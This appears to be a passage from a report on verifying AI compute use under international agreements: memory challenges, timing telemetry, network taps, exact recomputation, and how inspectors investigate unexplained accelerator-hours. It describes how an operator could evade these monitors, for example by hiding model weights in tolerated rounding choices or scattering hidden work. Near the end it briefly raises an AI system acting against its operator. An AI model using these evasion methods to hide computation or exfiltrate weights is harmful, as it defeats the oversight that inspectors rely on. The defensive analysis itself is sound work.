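An inspector can show that nothing substantial ran on an accelerator by keeping its memory full. In the simplest version of this idea, called memory exhaustion, the inspector fills 99% of the memory with random data and asks for it back at the end of the period. If the data stayed there throughout, any hidden program had only the remaining 1% to work in. At the invented site, this could replace the seals on spare nodes, and the operator could return a node to service without waiting for an inspector to visit.

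The operator could pass the simple version of the test by moving the data to a disk, using the memory, and then putting the data back. To catch this, the inspector repeatedly asks for a calculation that combines all the stored data with a fresh random number. An H100 can read its entire 80 gigabytes of memory in about 24 milliseconds. If the operator had moved just 5% of the data to a disk that delivers 10 gigabytes a second, fetching it would take 400 milliseconds, and the answer would be late. The inspector also has to fill the server's ordinary memory, because the operator could fetch data from there much faster than from a disk.

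In theory, a program can sometimes compute using memory that is already full, as long as it restores every bit afterwards. This probably isn't a practical way to train a model, but it means full memory does not strictly prove that no computation took place.

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* lists a forthcoming paper, "Computational accounting", that takes a similar approach. The method fills ordinary memory, accelerator memory and caches with data from an outside inspector, who then challenges random positions under a deadline. The overview explains that such tests are hard to run from a distance because a server reads its own memory in roughly 70 to 200 nanoseconds, and fetching data from another server's memory takes only one or two microseconds. A well-placed timer could in theory detect the difference, but Cankaya knows of no demonstration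 through a network. He treats memory challenges as an optional addition to other evidence.

Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, designed challenges that load different parts of the chip:

- hash puzzles, which thousands of small processing units can work on in parallel;
- chains of calculations in which each step needs the result of the one before;
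- large matrix multiplications, which use the units that do most of the work in AI;
- hashing of stored data, which takes longer if the data is not in the accelerator's own memory.

The inspector sends a new challenge at intervals, checks each answer and averages the response times. If she expects an otherwise idle accelerator to average two seconds or less, she rejects any slower average. An average of 2.6 seconds would suggest that another program was also using the accelerator.

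Monfared and colleagues describe these measurements as heuristic indicators, not proofs. The challenges show how busy the chip is only while they run, so a hidden program that paused quickly enough could escape detection. Frequent challenges make that harder but use computing time. Ten seconds an hour on every accelerator at the invented site would use 20,000 accelerator-hours a month. The method is better suited to accelerators that the operator reports as idle than to those running a declared job, because the challenges would slow the job down.

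### Taps on every network link

Cankaya and colleagues start from the fact that undeclared work is of little use to an operator who can't get the results out. Besides the taps that hash all outside traffic, including traffic to the operator's other sites, their design has several parts that turn the hashes into a test:

1. A device called an active warden sits on each link. It overwrites the parts of the network packets in which an operator could hide a message, and releases the packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing can't carry one either.
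2. The hashes go to the inspector over an optical fibre. A passive glass splitter gives the operator an identical copy of the signal, so the operator can confirm that none of its secrets are leaving with them.
3. The operator keeps the original traffic, or enough information to reproduce it exactly.
4. The inspector later picks hashes at random, and the operator feeds the matching traffic into an isolated group of computers inside the data centre.
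5. Those computers check the traffic against the hashes and re-run the work that supposedly produced it.

In Cankaya's version, the isolated group has at least three independent systems, one trusted by the operator, one by the inspector and one by a third party. The systems release a result only if they agree. An operator that can't supply the traffic behind a hash fails the test outright.

Suppose the operator trains a model on the ten unregistered nodes and sends the weights out disguised as answers to customers. The taps record that traffic like any other. If the inspector selects a sample of it and reruns the declared model on the declared questions, the output won't match the recorded answers.

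*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* expresses the same idea as a limit on information. The better a permitted computation predicts what the site sends, the less other information the site's output can carry. By the usual measure, an output that the inspector's computation predicts with probability *p* leaves log₂(1/*p*) bits unexplained. An output predicted with certainty leaves none, and one predicted with 93% probability leaves about 0.1 bits.

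### How many pieces of traffic to recompute

If 3,000 random checks of records find no faults, an inspector can be 95% confident that no more than 0.1% of records are faulty. The limit is 0.3% for 1,000 checks and 0.03% for 10,000.

At a large site, 0.1% of outgoing traffic can be a lot of data. Suppose all 10,000 accelerators at the invented site serve a language model, and each produces 2,000 tokens (word fragments) a second. With about 200 bytes of packaging around each token, as Cankaya and colleagues assume, the site sends about 10 petabytes a month. 0.1% of that is 10 terabytes, enough for ten copies of a one-terabyte model.

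The inspector would need about 31,000 checks to have a 95% chance of catching one such copy during the month, assuming that all records are the same size. If each check covered about 2,000 tokens, all the checks together would repeat only about three seconds of the site's output. The larger number of checks is therefore feasible, although recomputation may be much slower than the original work.

### Exact recomputation

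Sampling cannot catch data hidden in small differences that the inspector has agreed to tolerate. Accelerators round after each addition, so the result depends on the order of the additions, and recomputing an answer may give slightly different numbers and occasionally a different word. An operator could encode a secret message by choosing among the tolerated words, and every record would still pass inspection.

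Cankaya and colleagues estimate that such an operator could still use about 0.1 bits per token even with careful checks. On a cluster of 200,000 accelerators serving customers at full capacity, that is 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. The same transfer would take about 46 days at the invented site.

The remedy is to make the recomputation exact. Cankaya (2026) found in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that common inference software produces identical bits when the hardware type, software versions and other settings are the same, except in a few operations where parts of the chip add their results in whatever order they finish. Most of these settings stay fixed. The main one that varies is the batch size, the number of requests the accelerator handles together, which can be recorded as one number per step.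 Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of several Nvidia accelerators on ordinary processors, so the inspector doesn't need identical chips. The program matched a complete pass through a four-billion-parameter model.

Exact recomputation can sometimes reveal an unlogged request that the operator slipped into a batch with declared ones, because a different batch size usually changes the rounding in the answers to the declared requests. But some neighbouring batch sizes gave identical results. When the model was reading inputs of more than about 4,000 tokens, batch size eventually made no difference, so the rounding would not reveal an extra request.

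These results are for inference. Training is harder to check because each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so small differences build up. The inspector can limit this by starting from a saved checkpoint and repeating a short segment, as in Shavit's scheme, but she still has to allow for small differences, and a forger can exploit that allowance. Software that always adds numbers in the same order would make the allowance unnecessary. Cankaya and colleagues point to the Chinese company DeepSeek, which has published such software for its own large model and reports little loss of speed. An agreement could require operators to use similar software, though it would have to cover every type of training they run.

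### Training clusters and transfers between sites

The amount of traffic also makes training harder to monitor. A few hundred accelerators can serve a model while exchanging mostly questions and answers with the outside, so inspectors can put taps around each such group. For training, Cankaya would either put the taps around the whole cluster, so that the accelerators' constant exchanges of data stay inside the boundary, or tap the internal links and record only random samples of the light passing through them. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* notes that a recent plan for verifying the largest training runs still lists taps that keep up with full network speed as an open problem.

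An operator may also have good reasons to send large files between its own sites, such as training data or half-trained models. The inspector can't recompute such a file from one site's records if another site produced it. But she can require taps at both ends, check that the file received is the file sent, and trace it back to a declared job at the site that produced it. If that site has no taps, the transfer remains unexplained.

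Cankaya and colleagues constrain incoming data less. They do not try to stop an operator from hiding instructions or training data in what look like customers' questions, so their design relies on catching the results on the way out.

### Physical security and small results

Taps don't help if data can leave another way, such as through a hidden radio, a signal on the power cables or an employee with a disk. Cankaya proposes continuous monitoring of the building and everyone who enters, with filters on the power lines, radio jamming, and random inspections of the splitters and cables. He aims to keep hidden channels below a few kilobits a second, since he doesn't expect to block every signal. At one kilobit a second, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to transmit.

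However, the same channel could carry 11 megabytes a day, which is several thousand pages of text. The taps don't stop the work itself, and some undeclared work produces very short results. For example, an operator could use unlogged accelerators to compare training methods and would only need to learn which one worked best.

Even deliberate failures could carry that much information. The operator could cut off some answers at chosen points and blame faulty hardware. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that each cutoff could convey up to 13 bits. At the failure rate they use, the hypothetical site would have about five failures a day, which could convey up to about 60 bits in total. An employee who had seen the result could also remember it.

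Cankaya and colleagues accept this limit and leave covert work with very small outputs to other checks, such as taps inside the cluster and accounting for how much the accelerators computed. For large results, such as a hidden model, wipes make it hard to keep the result and taps make it hard to send it out. Detecting a month of small experiments still depends on accounting for the accelerator hours.

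### Cost

Cankaya thinks verification equipment should cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, if governments and companies are to accept it. Slowing training by 11 to 36% would exceed even the higher limit. Taps look cheaper. Stock exchanges already record their traffic, and Deutsche Börse's system in Frankfurt uses 60 devices to copy, time-stamp and store it. Cankaya and colleagues have not built a demonstration device, but they expect one to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months. The operator would also have to store the recorded traffic for as long as the agreement required.

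Slow checking methods can be practical when they apply only to a sample. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation gave a stated result without revealing its private inputs, so the operator would not have to put its data on anyone else's computers. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. At that rate, 31,000 proofs would take about 6,900 accelerator-hours, or 0.1% of the invented site's monthly total. Larger models would take longer. Such proofs also use whole numbers and do not yet reproduce an accelerator's exact rounding, so for now they would leave the operator some capacity for hidden messages that exact recomputation removes.

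## Investigating hours that remain unexplained

The 72,000 unexplained hours at the invented site are more than measurement error would usually produce, but the total alone isn't enough to tell what happened. If the hours are spread evenly over all 10,000 accelerators, each accelerator has about 14 unexplained minutes a day, which could easily come from a fault in the logs. The hours would look like a training run if they all came from 100 neighbouring accelerators running without a break.

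### Patterns in the unexplained hours

To tell such cases apart, the inspector sorts the unexplained intervals by node, time, length and network group (the nodes that share a switch). Network groups matter because an operator normally trains a model on nodes that are close together.

| Pattern | Innocent explanation | Undeclared use it could hide | Record that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few minutes after every job, on all nodes | The scheduler closes log entries before programs have stopped | Short programs run between jobs | The operating system's record of programs |
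| The same minutes every night, on all nodes | An automatic health check | Another program started at a set time | The check's code and a timed re-run |
| Several hours, on one node | A technician's test without a ticket | A user working outside a job | Login and program records |
| All month, on one rack, at a constant reading | A faulty power meter | A steady unlogged service | A second meter higher up the power supply |
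| Several days, on connected nodes that start and stop together | Full-load tests of new or repaired nodes | One large training job | Installation records, test results and switch traffic |

An innocent explanation also has to account for enough hours. Suppose the operator blames a scheduler that closes log entries two minutes early. If jobs use 64 accelerators on average, each job leaves about 2.1 accelerator-hours unexplained, so it would take nearly 34,000 jobs to account for all 72,000 hours. If the log has only 9,000 jobs for the month, the fault accounts for 19,200 hours, and the other 52,800 must have another cause.

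An operator who knows how inspectors sort the hours could split hidden work into short, scattered pieces. This is inefficient for training, because each piece has to load and save the model, but it works better for generating training data. So scattered hours suggest a logging fault but don't prove one.

The unexplained hours at the invented site come from the ten unregistered nodes and from 25 maintenance nodes that were all busy for the same 72 hours. The 25 nodes may have been running full-load tests after a firmware update. If so, the installation records should show the update just before the tests began, and the test program should have left results. Running the program again should also produce power readings that match the originals. Heavy traffic between the nodes would suggest training, although some hardware tests also load the network.

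The ten unregistered nodes may belong to a tenant or to a second scheduler that the operator forgot to declare. The tenant's or second scheduler's job log could then account for the 57,600 hours, but the operator would still have to explain why it didn't declare the nodes.

The inspector should also check for traffic between the two groups. At 40% utilization, the ten nodes could have performed 8.2 × 10²² operations and the 25 nodes 2.0 × 10²². Neither figure reaches the limit of 10²³ that Scher and colleagues proposed for fine-tuning, but a single job using both groups would just exceed it. At higher utilization, the ten nodes alone could exceed it.

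### From a question to a penalty

Baker and colleagues list five increasingly severe responses to ambiguous findings. The mildest is a request for clarification, which takes some of an honest operator's staff time. They cite a 1985 study of arms control by Allan Krass, who recommended a permanent commission of experts from all parties to deal promptly with misunderstandings and technical violations.

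An inspector reveals what she has noticed when she asks even a simple question. If she asks about 25 particular nodes on three particular days, a dishonest operator can write a false repair ticket to explain those hours. She should therefore get copies of all the month's tickets and login records before saying which hours she is asking about.

If the answers don't account for the hours, the inspector runs a focused investigation, interviewing more people, testing more chips and re-running more of the declared work in the area under suspicion. This takes more of the operator's staff time and computing, which Baker and colleagues see as a useful incentive to keep good records.

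When some findings are ambiguous, nuclear inspectors similarly "re-establish the physical inventory" of the plant, which the IAEA calls "time consuming and costly". At the invented site, three people could recount the nodes in two days. The operator would have to stop moving machines during the count, so some repairs would wait.

A recount would show whether there are more unregistered nodes, but not what the known ones did last month. According to the IAEA's glossary, an anomaly from a camera or seal does not necessarily mean that anyone removed nuclear material, and inspectors ultimately resolve it by verifying the material itself. Data-centre investigators can't inspect past accelerator-hours, so they rely more on records and witnesses.

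The third response is to use more intrusive checks than the agreement normally allows. A test that usually reports only whether the operator complied might report details, and even a few kilobytes could reveal an algorithm. More people might also examine the declarations, starting with the operator's own employees and ending with inspectors who read its code. This step may harm an honest operator the most, because nobody can take back a trade secret once a rival has seen it.

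A precautionary pause means switching off some or all of the operator's declared clusters during the investigation. It stops any violation on the declared machines but does not affect a hidden data centre. At $2 per accelerator-hour, the H100 price in one of Baker and colleagues' cost estimates, pausing the whole site would cost $480,000 a day. Pausing only the 35 suspect nodes would cost about $13,000 a day, and an honest operator would lose even less if those nodes were already out for repair. Baker and colleagues reserve pauses for extreme cases.

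The last response is a partial penalty, or one applied with some probability, to deter an operator from combining many ambiguous violations into a large one. An honest operator with poor records could be penalized for something it didn't do. One option would be to make the operator switch off and seal 13 nodes for the next month, which would offset slightly more than the 72,000 hours without requiring a finding of guilt.

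### What staff could know

Undeclared work on known machines needs people to arrange it. Baker and colleagues list four groups: engineers who do the work or alter a permitted project to hide it, officials who order it, specialists who defeat the monitoring, and staff who manage the cluster.

Each person involved may know only part of what happened. The cluster manager who withdrew the 25 nodes from normal use should know who asked for them. A technician should know whether the nodes were faulty, or at least whether someone told her to leave them alone. An engineer may know what the program computed. The inspector can interview them separately and compare their answers with the tickets. People who have agreed on a false story may find it hard to keep the details consistent. Baker and colleagues advise against developing better lie detectors for such interviews, because governments could abuse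 them.

Some employees may want to report a violation, and the operator may try to stop them. Encrypted messages are little help to someone whose computer is compromised or whose screen is on camera. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that operators regularly send relevant staff to a building that the inspectors have secured. All visits would last equally long, so the length of a visit wouldn't reveal who had reported something.

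Employees may also have useful information without knowing that anyone broke a rule. During a visit, a technician could use a supervised computer, whose screen neither the inspector nor the operator can see, to read the operator's declarations about her work. The inspector would check a hash to confirm that these declarations match the ones the inspector received. If the technician reads that she repaired 25 nodes and knows she didn't, she has found a false record. To protect the operator's secrets, both sides would agree beforehand on what inspectors may ask and what employees may disclose.

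Rewards can encourage whistleblowers to come forward. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes a US case in which three whistleblowers revealed that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused up to $58 billion of customers' funds a day. The bank paid $415 million to settle, and the whistleblowers received $83 million. Employees reporting on their own government would face much greater danger than those reporting on a company. Baker and colleagues mention asylum as a further incentive. They also suggest paying only for allegations that inspectors can confirm independently, since rewards encourage false ones too.

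The chance that someone reports a violation depends heavily on how many people are involved. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4. If each of 287 accomplices had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94%. With five accomplices it would be only 5%, and five people might be enough to run a job on 35 nodes. An operator would also choose those five for their loyalty, which would lower the chance further. Wasil and colleagues name secrecy and small teams as the main ways to defeat whistleblowing.

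There may be even fewer witnesses as AI systems take over engineering work. Baker and colleagues suggest that agreements could require these systems to refuse to help with violations and to report them. People could remove that behaviour, but they would then be potential witnesses. For a gap as small as the one at the invented site, consistent interviews prove little, though an interview that reveals a contradiction is useful evidence.

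### Deterrence and false alarms

Cankaya argues that inspectors don't need to catch every violation, because a state in such an agreement wants to keep its cheating secret. It therefore has to evade detection every time, whereas an open attacker can try again after each failure. He draws on work by the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain.

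The figures for the invented site partly support this. With a 1% false alarm rate, the monthly test catches 72,000 hidden hours only 37% of the time. But if the errors are independent from month to month, a violator who hides that much every month has a 99.6% chance of setting off at least one alarm in a year.

In the comments on Cankaya's overview, one reader objects that this approach works only if an alarm means cheating. A violator could keep its activity within the normal range of errors and rely on frequent false alarms to make inspectors ignore anomalies. Cankaya acknowledges in the overview that a failed check doesn't show whether the cause was cheating, a random hardware error or a mistake in the checking software. If inspectors excuse every failure, the checks won't deter cheating, but they will destroy the agreement if they treat every failure as a violation. He cites the overconfident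 assessments of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

The chance that an alarm comes from a violator depends on how common cheating is. Suppose one site in twenty hides 72,000 hours a month. About two in three alarms come from violators if the false alarm rate is 1%, but only two in five if it is 5%. A second alarm at the same site is strong evidence of cheating if the errors are independent, but a faulty meter can cause an alarm every month until somebody repairs it.

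The deterrent therefore depends on how often inspectors trace genuine alarms to a violation. If they do so for half of them, the violator's chance of being exposed within a year falls from 99.6% to 91%. If they dismiss nine in ten, it falls to 36%. The critic is right that dismissing alarms can ruin the deterrent, but most of it survives even if only half of the investigations succeed.

The same reader's claim that the detector's false alarm rate limits what any later investigation can establish seems too strong, because an investigation can use evidence the detector never had, such as installation records or a technician's account. But inspectors have limited time, and hundreds of false alarms a month would leave them unable to investigate properly. The reader was mainly criticizing AI software that judges whether a workload had a forbidden purpose, a task much more prone to error than counting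 machines. At the invented site, 57,600 of the 72,000 hours come from nodes that are physically present but missing from the register, so a false reading can't explain them.

Another reader points out that deterrence assumes a violator who minds getting caught. An AI system acting against its operator's wishes might not.

### Terms to agree before the first alarm

Cankaya wants operators and inspectors to agree on a procedure that ends by attributing each anomaly to error or malice, but does not specify the details. Operators and inspectors should first run tests together, so that both sides know which faults are common.

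They also need a fault allowance, which is the failure rate above which faults are treated as suspicious. Cankaya proposes one partly to protect the operator, since an inspector's device could be built to leak a bit of secret information with each deliberate failure. A commenter worries that the operator could exploit such an allowance. Hours without a reading because of a fault should therefore count against the site's monthly allowance of 29,000 undeclared hours.

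The operator has to keep records for longer than the slowest test takes to raise an alarm. Page's test takes a year on average to detect 29,000 hidden hours a month, so two years would be a reasonable minimum for job logs, tickets and power readings. At 125 gigabytes a day, the power readings would fill about 46 terabytes a year. Customers' questions and training data are more sensitive, and Baker and colleagues suggest keeping them perhaps only for days if nothing looks wrong. But if the operator deletes that data after a week, data from day 9 will be gone before the monthly account closes. A daily check for large blocks of unexplained hours would let the inspector order the operator to keep the relevant data before it is deleted.

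Nuclear safeguards provide precedents for deadlines. The standard safeguards agreement quoted by Nuclear Policy 101 (2025) requires at least 24 hours' notice for some inspections and a week for others. The state may send people to accompany the inspectors as long as they don't cause delays. An IAEA guide describes randomly timed inspections at fuel plants, where operators keep material available for an agreed period, normally one to three working days. It also recommends practising unannounced inspections before relying on them. Resolving anomalies needs a deadline too, and FDD (2017) includes the time needed to resolve them among the conditions for the IAEA's timeliness goal.

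An AI agreement might give an operator a week to produce documents, but the operator could erase a node in much less than 24 hours. Inspectors would therefore need the right to isolate suspect nodes immediately and examine them later.

The agreement must also specify who has to explain what. The inspector could reasonably be expected to identify the accelerators and times and show that her meters were working. The operator would then explain the hours, since it holds most of the records. Baker and colleagues note that refusing to cooperate could count as a procedural violation and as a sign of a more serious one. According to Carnegie Endowment (2013), unjustified limits on inspectors' access are by far the most important sign of concealment, and occurred in every recent case of a state later found in violation. Those cases don't show how often compliant states also limit access, so a refusal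 is stronger evidence when the operator gives no reason or the reason proves false.

If an operator cooperates but has lost its records and can't explain the 14,400 hours on the maintenance nodes by the deadline, the inspector could count them as undeclared use against the yearly limit. She would need further evidence, such as a forged repair ticket, to conclude that the operator hid the hours deliberately.
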